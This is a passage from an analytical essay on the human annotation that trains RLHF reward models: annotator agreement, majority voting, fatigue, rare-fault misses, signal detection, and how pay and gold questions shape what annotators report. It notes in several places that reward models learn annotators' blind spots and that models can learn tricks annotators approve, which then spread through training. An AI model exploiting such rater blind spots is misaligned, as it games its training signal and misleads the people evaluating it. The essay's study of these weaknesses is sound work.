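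That second solution matters when annotators share a blind spot. Suppose that in 20% of pairs, one output has a hidden fault that also makes it look better, and each annotator picks the faulty output 95% of the time. They are still right 84% of the time on the other 80% of pairs, as before. Overall agreement rises from 73% to about 77%, while accuracy falls from 84% to 68%. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the annotation had improved.

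Some evidence suggests that ordinary errors are close to independent. In the summarisation study, taking the majority choice of three contractors instead of one raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the errors were fully independent, agreement would have risen to about 78%. But this comparison would not reveal a kind of fault that contractors and researchers all missed.

Annotators can agree because they miss the same error. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. In its data, the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, though one click would have revealed the problem. Two annotators who don't click will agree, and the reward model will learn to score replies with links higher whether or not the links work.

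Strict guidelines can lead annotators to agree on useless answers. Kraus and Kroll recount a study in which UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were and focused on getting high agreement. They got it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

In the walking experiments, annotators agreed most in the final rounds, and training on human judgements fell behind after those rounds. Metcalf and colleagues compared the crowd with a program that knew the true score for each task. Figures trained on either source did about equally well up to the last round of feedback. Afterwards, those trained on human choices reached 61% of the achievable score on standing, compared with 96% for those trained on the program's choices. The gaps for walking and running were smaller. One figure meant to learn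 to walk ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes misread an output or press the wrong key. Extra judgements cancel out most of these slips.

Vague guidelines cause disagreements that extra judgements won't settle. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may apply their own meaning consistently. In the NVIDIA project, weighted kappa for coherence began at 0.169, and the team had to clarify, among other things, whether an answer should be coherent with earlier parts of the conversation. Kappa later reached 0.387, but the team was also removing annotations by then, so clearer guidelines may account for only part of the rise.

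Annotators can agree closely when they have time to work out shared definitions. In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers labeled a sample of conversations from Anthropic's data by the human value each expressed, such as justice or the search for information. After several rounds of discussion, they reached an alpha of 0.85 on 200 test items.

Other disagreements come from differences in taste or values. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs where annotators preferred different outputs and at least one of them had a clear preference. They made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of the NVIDIA data. The team then read samples of these pairs and recorded what had divided people, often finding more than one cause:

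| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | NVIDIA data |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that developers should stop treating it all as noise. The samples were small, and identifying the causes of disagreement required judgement. When three of the researchers identified causes separately, they agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

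The row on errors is the most relevant to whether annotators catch faults. In about one in seven disputed pairs (one in four in the NVIDIA data), at least one output contained an error that some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. A developer who sees only a two-to-one vote cannot tell whether the dissenter prefers shorter answers or has found an invented fact.

Disagreement seems to depend on how annotators are asked, not simply on how hard an item is. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that students disputed mostly different items when choosing between replies than when rating replies singly, with an overlap of about a quarter. A developer who discards disputed items as ambiguous may therefore be discarding items that people would have agreed on if asked differently.

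### Answers with no stable preference behind them

People also answer questions on which they have no real opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse showed this in 1964 with surveys in which many respondents gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question again. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this also happens in annotation, and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine judgements.

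Ghafouri and colleagues' first dataset, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and some people rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 repeats that differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% involved content too trivial for anyone to have a preference about, and that another 32% involved people making up their minds on the spot. In one of the latter cases, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Because the 44 repeats were chosen for being inconsistent, these percentages do not measure how common inconsistency is.

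The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of that. One hundred people rated how harmful prompts were, again out of 100, and some prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Ratings of these equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a differently worded request to raise the reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

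The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, so their inconsistency was not just random noise that averaging over enough people would remove. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

That is a large effect for a seemingly routine decision about whose answers to keep, but it does not show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select people who find nearly everything harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that inconsistency had little to do with people's demographics, politics or psychology, so inconsistent annotators would be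 hard to screen out in advance.

### What happens to a minority judgement

If three annotators each have a 20% chance of noticing a fault, independently of each other, at least two of them notice it with probability

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 10.4\%$$

At least one of them notices it with probability $1 - 0.8^3$, or 48.8%. If a majority has to notice before anything happens, the developer loses nearly four-fifths of the faults that somebody saw. A separate flag, which any one annotator could raise for someone else to check, would keep them all. Adding annotators makes the difference larger:

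| Annotators | A majority notices | At least one notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |
| 11 | 1% | 91% |

Majority voting improves accuracy when each annotator is more likely than not to be right, but it lowers accuracy on faults that most annotators miss.

Annotators also flag outputs that are fine, which adds to the reviewing. Suppose each of the three wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, and 20 outputs in 1,000 are faulty. If every output with at least one flag were reviewed, there would be about 150 to review, of which 10 would be faulty. If only outputs flagged by a majority were reviewed, there would be about nine, of which two would be faulty. Reviewing every flagged output therefore finds five times as many faults for about 16 times as much reviewing. The extra reviewing is probably worthwhile for medical advice but probably not for restaurant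 suggestions.

Under the NVIDIA procedure, a lone objection can be discarded without anyone deciding that it was wrong. Suppose that two annotators give an answer 4 out of 5 for helpfulness and a third, who has spotted a serious error, gives it 1. Because the gap is so large, the supplier brings in two more annotators. The team then keeps the three ratings closest to each other, so the low rating is kept only if both new annotators also spot the error. If each independently has a 20% chance of doing so, that happens one time in 25.

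Voting before training also makes the reward model more one-sided. Suppose everyone who misses the fault prefers the faulty output. If the developer trains on every individual choice, 20% of the choices favour the sound output, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the faulty one a reward that is higher by $\ln(80/20)$, or about 1.4. If the developer trains on majority verdicts, only about 10% favour the sound output, and the gap grows to about 2.2. Collecting a single judgement per comparison, as Stiennon and colleagues usually did, keeps the minority's share at 20% overall, but no single comparison shows that annotators disagreed.

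Training on every individual choice does not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a reward model's two scores could identify the pairs that had divided annotators. With standard reward models, it did slightly worse than chance, even when the models had trained on all the annotations. The team then built reward models that predict a spread of opinion for each output instead of one score. The best of these ranked a divisive pair as more divisive than an agreed one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on the NVIDIA data. These results are modest, but the MultiPref model predicted people's choices as accurately as the standard models did.

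An older alternative is to give some annotators more weight. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a line of work, going back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, that estimates each annotator's reliability and the most likely true answers together, and has often beaten simple majority votes. Without known answers, though, these methods have to infer reliability from how annotators' answers fit together, so an annotator who often catches what others miss can look unreliable.

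These choices also affect whose values a model learns. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and argues that the aggregation method determines which views reach the model. A vote also handles every disagreement in the same way, although a question of value may have no correct answer, while a question such as whether a citation in a legal memo is relevant usually has one, which the minority may have found.

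### Whether agreement makes better training data

Developers have good reason to prefer judgements that people agree on, since disputed ones contain more noise. The NVIDIA dataset provides the strongest support for this approach. A reward model trained on it, with only about 10,000 pairs, scored 92.0% on the standard RewardBench test and ranked first in June 2024. Reward models built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% with the new data and 66.1% with NVIDIA's previous dataset, which had used one annotator per output. But the new dataset also contained answers from stronger models, so agreement was not the only difference.

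More controlled experiments found that the comparisons with the highest agreement are not always the best training data. Gooding and Mansoor took four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the summarisation data and trained a reward model on each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered a spread of levels, and one was chosen at random. The model trained on the spread best predicted people's choices on new comparisons, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement set did clearly worst. Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that people agree most on easy comparisons, from which a model learns little.

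Metcalf and colleagues found much the same with the simulated figure. They trained on 100 pairs chosen for high agreement, for low agreement or at random, and scored the results against a figure trained on the true objective, which counts as 1:

| How the pairs were chosen | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| For high agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
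| For low agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random selection was better for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within the normal variation between attempts. Each figure is based on only one round of feedback, so these results are weak evidence about a full training run.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared their reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, and here high-agreement data did better on one measure. For factual consistency with the article, the reward model trained on high-agreement data had a correlation of 0.75 with the experts, compared with 0.35 for the one trained on a spread of agreement levels. The model trained on the spread did better on relevance and coherence. This may be because people tend to agree about plain factual errors, while disputed pairs teach a reward model more about style and emphasis. If so, the best data for predicting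 which output people will choose may not be the best for detecting false outputs.

Filtering for agreement also affects the tests developers use to check reward models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" choices for its tests because people were so inconsistent about the "slightly better" ones. *RMB* checked its AI judges against pairs on which all three annotators had agreed. Both filters make the tests more reliable but leave out pairs in which only one annotator noticed something wrong.

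## Fatigue, repetition and faults that rarely appear

An annotator who catches a fault at nine in the morning may miss the same fault at four in the afternoon because they are tired. Monotonous work can dull attention much sooner, sometimes within half an hour, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also tend to miss things that seldom occur, even early in the day. This is called the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain the fault. A good night's sleep should cure tiredness but may do little about misses caused by rarity, so it matters which cause is at work.

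Studies of people who judge text say little about any of them. The better measurements come from people who inspect images.

### Tiredness in text annotation

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, the 2025 study of three groups of five annotators, reports a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour for people choosing between two outputs, 0.06 for people rating on a five-point scale, and 0.03 for people using the paper's own scheme. These figures are weak evidence that quality falls during a session and almost no evidence of how fast it falls, because the paper does not define quality for this measure or give session lengths or margins of error. Elsewhere, the paper calculates quality from confidence, decisiveness and consistency, none of which depends on whether a judgement was right. The loss also cannot stay steady for long. If quality runs from 0 to 1,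 an annotator who began at 0.8 and lost 0.08 an hour would reach zero after ten hours.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, while software logged the time of every label. Over seven batches and about ten weeks, their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot. All three sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But speed does not seem to explain the falling agreement, because the students sped up most well before the sharpest drop and were no more likely to disagree about tweets they had labelled quickly.

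Fatigue may not explain much of it either. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. If the tweets came in random order, a perfectly attentive annotator would produce runs averaging about 1.6, given the dataset's final mix of labels. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students worked. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when the gap was more than a day. Later batches coincided with university deadlines, and the students spread them over more days.

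Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. But agreement of 0.98 is remarkably high for a subjective task. The students were supposed to work independently, but perhaps those working at the same time also talked to each other. If so, agreement fell partly because they conferred less. The study also had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it cannot show whether the students made more mistakes.

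*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) also found a change between days but none within them. Two annotators marked which uses of antithesis in research papers they found annoying. One marked 5.6% of the items from recent papers in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, whereas tiredness should have made it drift. The sample is tiny and annoyance is a matter of taste, so the result is weak evidence about missed errors.

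Older studies contain hints of fatigue. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people labelling conversations in a laboratory began to show signs of it after an hour. In the data behind *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), people sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets, presumably as they got used to the task. The researchers used only each person's first 50 tweets, partly because of possible signs of fatigue later on. Annotators very likely do get tired, but nobody has measured well how many more faults they miss as a result.

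### Order effects

An annotator's last judgement can affect the next one. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether each answer in existing datasets depended on the previous one, after allowing for the correct answer. In two tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding which of two events happened first, workers were less likely to give the same answer twice in a row (excluding those who gave the same answer to everything). In a translation task with a 100-point scale, the effect was the opposite, and a good translation raised the score of the next one.

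Avoiding repeats may be a form of the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect even a short run to contain the usual mix of answers. An annotator who has just rejected two outputs for inventing facts might be too willing to accept a third. Contrast may also explain it, since a bad item can make the next one look better. In the translation task, workers may have used their last score as an anchor and adjusted from it.

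These effects are small and don't look like fatigue. Among reliable workers, the influence of the previous translation was strongest in the first third of a 100-item batch and about two-thirds weaker by the last third, probably because people were still working out how to use the scale at the start. A translation that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than one that followed a bad one. The gap was still 0.12 after averaging the scores of 15 workers, because they had all seen the items in the same order.

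Mathur and colleagues recommend shuffling the items separately for each worker so that the errors cancel out across workers. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) did this, but one of its annotators still noticed that seeing several highly subjective texts in a row made them score the next ones lower. Shuffling also cannot cancel out errors within a comparison that only one person judges.

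### Hungry judges and long sessions

The best-known evidence that fatigue distorts judgement comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that judges granted about 65% of requests just after a food break, and that the rate fell almost to zero before the next one. Tired or hungry judges seemed to be falling back on the easier decision, which was to deny the request.

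But the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come at the end of a session. In 2016 Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, and used simulations to show that much of the same pattern would appear if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break. Hunger may still have had some effect, but the data are not enough to determine how much. Annotation logs have the same weakness if annotators can skip difficult tasks or postpone them.

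Breast screening in England provides a much cleaner test. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 experts on mammograms from more than a million women. In one arm of the trial, two experts read each set of cases in opposite orders, so one expert's early cases were the other's late ones. The share of cancers they detected did not fall even when they read as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most experts more than two hours. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Because detection held steady, the drop in recalls was mainly a drop in false alarms.

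Decades of research had predicted the opposite. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Many later experiments found similar declines, and some employers and regulators now require breaks. Guidance for cervical screening in Britain's National Health Service calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules for airport baggage screening call for one every 20 to 30. In the United States, regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 limit a person screening cervical smears by eye to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That leaves nearly five minutes per slide. Time targets in annotation instead set a minimum pace.

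*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments from screening on the grounds that Mackworth's observers had only a moment to see each jump, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has finished with it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues add that the screening experts chose their own breaks and may have cared more about the result than volunteers watching a clock. An AI's output also stays on the screen, so an annotator working at their own pace is more like a mammogram reader than a radar operator.

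A tight timer may remove that advantage. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who showed little sign of a decline over time at low or medium workloads, but did show one when the workload was high. Self-paced work carries some risk too. In Norwegian data on 610,104 women, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms by the hundredth case of a session than in the first ten. That study did not control the order of cases, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

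### How rarity raises the miss rate

In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in simulated baggage images and varied how often a target was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether this also happens to experts doing their real jobs. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Even then, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer,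 and missed 12% of the cancers. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible to someone expecting to see cancer.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than their cancer rates. The radiologists knew they were in a study when they were in the laboratory, and may have looked harder there. Evans and colleagues think motivation would, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They could not completely separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the cancer rate, because nobody can raise the rate in a real clinic to 50% without the staff noticing.

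### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones from the amount of evidence they want before they object. Suppose each output gives the annotator some level of suspicion. Faulty outputs tend to arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the annotator needs a threshold above which to object. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs they object to, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound ones. The ability to tell them apart is

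$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(50\%) = 0$, $z(84\%) \approx 1$ and $z(16\%) \approx -1$. The threshold has its own measure, the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a positive one means that the person is reluctant to object.

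With a $d'$ of 2, a neutral annotator catches 84% of faults and raises false alarms on 16% of sound outputs. Suppose the annotator has learned to raise false alarms on only 2% of sound outputs. Since $d'$ is still 2 and $z(2\%)$ is about −2.05, $z$ of the hit rate must be about −0.05, which means a hit rate of 48%. The annotator can distinguish good outputs from bad as well as before, but now approves 52% of faulty outputs instead of 16%.

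When faults are rare, there are good reasons to become this strict. With a prevalence of $p$, the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts overall is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a prevalence of 1% and a $d'$ of 2, that is about 2.3. The table shows the result for 1,000 outputs, ten of them faulty:

| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
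| Neutral | 8.4 of 10 | 157 | 84.1% |
| 2% false alarms | 4.8 of 10 | 20 | 97.5% |
| Most correct verdicts | 1.0 of 10 | 0.5 | 99.05% |

An annotator who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss nine faults in ten. They will be right 99.05% of the time, barely more often than someone who approves everything. Penalties for false alarms would raise the threshold further. A neutral annotator catches far more faults, but about 95% of their objections are wrong, and someone has to review every objection.

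The radiologists raised false alarms on 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, which by the same formulas gives a $d'$ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic. If only their threshold had changed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The rest of the increase would have to come from less thorough searching, other differences between the two settings, or chance, since the sample had only 50 cancers.

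### How robust the prevalence effect is

Across many experiments, a change in threshold seems to be the main cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, covering letters, objects, simulated baggage and medical images. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, and had no reliable effect on $d'$. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because effects tended to be larger in smaller studies, a common sign that unimpressive results went unpublished. The researchers also could not obtain usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

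The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after each item whether they had been right, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, the shift disappeared in some tasks, including one about spotting road hazards, and reversed in some classification tasks, where people began to include milder examples of a category as clear ones became rare. Rarity may therefore affect annotators less than the laboratory figures suggest if they rarely hear whether their judgements were right. They may also start objecting to trivial flaws as serious ones become less common.

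Boredom may explain part of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in several analyses their minds wandered more when targets were rare. Prevalence added little to predictions of accuracy once the researchers accounted for mind wandering.

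Dewis and colleagues still believe that rarity has some direct effect, because several of their statistical models fitted almost equally well and two decades of other research support this. But if mind wandering is a large part of the problem, rarity and monotony are more closely linked than they seem, and more varied work could help annotators find rare faults. Habit may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some people press the "nothing there" key so often that they press it before they have finished looking.

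The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It mixed in short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

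### From images to text and code

None of these search experiments required anyone to follow an argument or a program, so applying them to annotation takes some guesswork. The change in threshold should carry over fairly well, because it concerns how much evidence people want before they report something, and it appears with very different kinds of image. Comparisons complicate this, since the annotator has to pick an output and cannot simply report that nothing is wrong. But the annotator will still reject a faulty output only if their suspicion outweighs whatever makes it attractive, and someone who has almost never found an invented citation will probably give that suspicion less weight.

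People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. An annotator might check fewer citations after the last 50 turned out to be genuine, or read the main path of a program and skip the code that handles unusual inputs. Either choice is reasonable given what the annotator has found so far.

Annotators have an advantage over radiologists because they see faults of some kind all the time. This should keep them looking, but mostly for familiar faults. In one of the seven unsuccessful or partly successful attempts to help searchers, people looked for several kinds of target, some common and some rare, but this did not improve detection of the rare ones. Radiologists also know what a tumour looks like, while annotators may face a kind of perverse solution they have never seen.

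Researchers could test this directly by planting the same faults in 1% of the AI outputs shown to some annotators and 50% of those shown to others. This would be expensive because, at 1%, an annotator would have to judge 5,000 outputs to see 50 faults, which would take about 79 hours at 57 seconds each.

How common a fault is also changes during training. When a trick that annotators like first appears in a model's outputs, it is rare, and they are least likely to notice it. If they approve it, training makes it more common. They are then more likely to notice it, but both outputs in a comparison may use the trick, in which case choosing between them cannot penalize it.

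## How pay and monitoring shape what annotators report

An annotator who suspects a fault has to decide whether to spend time confirming it and whether to report it. The pay scheme determines how much money they lose by taking that time. Monitoring, or the employer's checks on their work, can make it risky to give an unexpected answer, even a correct one.

### What an extra five minutes costs

Employers have four main ways to pay for judgements:

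- Hourly pay covers all the time an annotator works.
- Pay per task is a fixed sum for each completed task, however long it takes.
- Capped hourly pay covers the time spent on each task, but only up to the time target.
- An accuracy bonus comes on top of one of these and depends on some measure of quality that the employer can check.

Several contractors on Google projects have described five-minute limits. Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature for The Verge, reposted as *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"), describes a pay cut on a separate project. In late 2025 Mercor ended a project that paid $21 an hour for tagging Instagram videos, then invited the same workers to do the same job for $16.

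At $16 an hour, five minutes of work earns $1.33. If the hourly rate is $r$, the time target is $T$ and the annotator takes $t$ minutes, capped pay works out at

$$\text{pay per hour worked} = r \times \frac{\min(t, T)}{t}$$

An annotator who takes ten minutes to check the task properly still earns $1.33, so their wage falls to $8 an hour. The table compares the schemes:

| Time taken | Hourly pay | $1.33 per task | Hourly pay capped at five minutes |
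|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $16.00 an hour | $26.67 an hour | $16.00 an hour |
| 5 minutes | $16.00 an hour | $16.00 an hour | $16.00 an hour |
| 10 minutes | $16.00 an hour | $8.00 an hour | $8.00 an hour |
| 15 minutes | $16.00 an hour | $5.33 an hour | $5.33 an hour |

The cap is somewhat better for quality than pay per task, because annotators don't earn a higher wage by finishing in three minutes. The two schemes are equally bad for tasks that take longer than the target.

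Annotators who spend longer on a task will usually find nothing more. Suppose that 2% of tasks contain a fault that a ten-minute check would find and a five-minute check would miss. An annotator who always takes ten minutes gives up $1.33 per task, or about $67 for each additional fault they find. An accuracy bonus would have to be at least $67 per additional fault to make up for this loss, and twice that if only 1% of tasks had such a fault. Lifting the cap would cost the developer the same $67 in wages for each additional fault.

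Checking selectively is much cheaper. If half of these faults are in the tenth of tasks that look most suspicious, an annotator who spends extra time only on those tasks gives up about $13 per fault. But under a cap, the annotator still loses that money and the developer gets the benefit.

### Testimony about unpaid time

The best public evidence that annotators work under something like a time cap comes from their accounts to reporters. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, told Dzieza that monitoring software tracked his work to the second and that he could lose pay for time it classed as unproductive. He sometimes saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target on a difficult task and hoped it would be all right, and the next day they were gone. Chris began turning off the clock when he reached the target and finishing the task unpaid.

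In this account, Chris capped his own pay at the target because he was afraid of losing the work. Nobody had told him that his pay stopped there. He also couldn't know why his colleagues had disappeared, and Mercor removes people for other reasons. The company told Dzieza that its projects can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something closer to a full-time job.

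Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers. Nearly all of those who had worked for Mercor said that requirements grew as projects went on, while pay and the time allowed shrank. People who agree to talk to a reporter are probably unhappier than average, but the article gives a plausible commercial reason for the pattern. A data company quotes a price to an AI developer, the developer changes its instructions, and the tasks take longer than the company expected when it set the price. The company then has to cut pay, speed people up or lose money.

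Unpaid work hides this problem from the people who set the targets. If Chris spends eight minutes on a task but records five, they may conclude from the log that five minutes was enough. His judgement may be better than they would expect for his pay, but the next annotator gets the same target and may not be willing to work the extra three minutes unpaid.

### What gold questions reward

Employers need some way to find annotators who aren't reading the outputs. One contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies told 404 Media that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst output (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Gold questions, which have known correct answers, are good at detecting random guessing. If an employer mixes in 20 gold questions with two possible answers each and requires 18 correct, someone who guesses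 will pass about once in 5,000 attempts.

Annotators can fail a check based on gold questions because they noticed a fault that the answer key missed. Suppose the check has 20 questions, the pass mark is 18, and a careful annotator gets 95% of gold questions right. With a perfect key, this annotator fails about 8% of the time. If the key misses a fault in one question, an annotator who sees the fault and answers accordingly is marked wrong on that question and fails about 25% of the time, while an equally careful annotator who overlooks it is marked right and fails about 7% of the time.

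Employers usually choose gold questions with obvious answers, which reduces the risk of judging a careful annotator careless. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) give a good reason for this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*: when thoughtful people would split evenly on a question, a "wrong" answer doesn't show that the annotator was careless. They also recommend that gold questions look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't recognize them and take care only on those.

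Liu and colleagues find gold questions cheaply by using a reward model to select the comparisons it is most certain about. On the most certain tenth of comparisons, the model matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried. But a reward model repeats its annotators' mistakes. If annotators approved responses that used a trick, the model could confidently prefer another response that uses it, and that comparison could become a gold question with the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidates, which would help if the experts notice the trick.

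Even when the answer key is correct, gold questions test only for faults the employer already knows about. An annotator who has passed hundreds of them has learned what kinds of fault the employer looks for, and has no financial reason to look for others.

### Scoring against other annotators

Without an answer key, an employer can score annotators by how often they agree with each other. NVIDIA's team did a version of this by removing annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest.

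Suppose one annotator in five notices a fault, and the employer compares each annotator's answer with a randomly chosen colleague's. If everyone answers honestly, an annotator who reports the fault will match the colleague 20% of the time, and one who gives the popular answer will match 80% of the time. If the others who noticed the fault realise this and give the popular answer, an annotator who reports it will never match. Voting already discards most minority judgements, and this kind of scoring gives annotators a reason not to submit them.

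Scoring against other annotators can still improve ordinary accuracy. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared more than a dozen incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The two schemes that clearly worked best were penalising workers for disagreeing with others and tying their pay to predicting others' answers. According to the researchers' summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. Purely social or psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

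If most workers are usually right, thinking about what others will say leads them toward the correct answer, which would explain these results. But it leads them away from the correct answer when most people miss a fault. The experiment did not test whether workers who had seen such a fault kept quiet about it. Annotators rarely know how many others have noticed a fault, and those who think it is obvious will expect colleagues to report it too. Many people would also report it regardless of the score. Annotators clearly have an incentive to stay quiet, but how often they act on it is unknown.

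### Skipping and standing

Annotators who are paid per task earn nothing for the time they spend reading an output if they skip it because they cannot judge it. At $16 an hour, two minutes of reading is worth 53 cents, a small loss that becomes considerable if they skip several tasks an hour. Guessing takes only a few more seconds and earns the full $1.33 for the task.

There is little public evidence on whether employers also count skipped tasks against annotators. Many respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey skipped tasks, which suggests that skipping doesn't always lead to dismissal. The rules for rejected work are clearer. On Mechanical Turk, when an employer rejects an answer, the worker loses the payment and their approval rating falls. A worker who fears rejection may therefore prefer to skip a difficult task, while one who fears that skipping will count against them has a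 reason to guess.

Annotators often have to work out what their employer measures. Dzieza reports that workers on Surge AI's platform can log in to find no tasks and no explanation, which they call "the dash of death". One man, who had been teaching voice models to respond with suitable emotion, wondered whether the quality of his work had slipped or he had worked too much. Someone in that position will probably try not to stand out on any measure, including time taken, tasks skipped and disagreement with other annotators.

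### When money buys accuracy

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. They attributed this to anchoring, because workers who were paid more also thought their work was worth more and so felt no more motivated than the others. Paying for a completed quota produced better work for less money than paying for each item.

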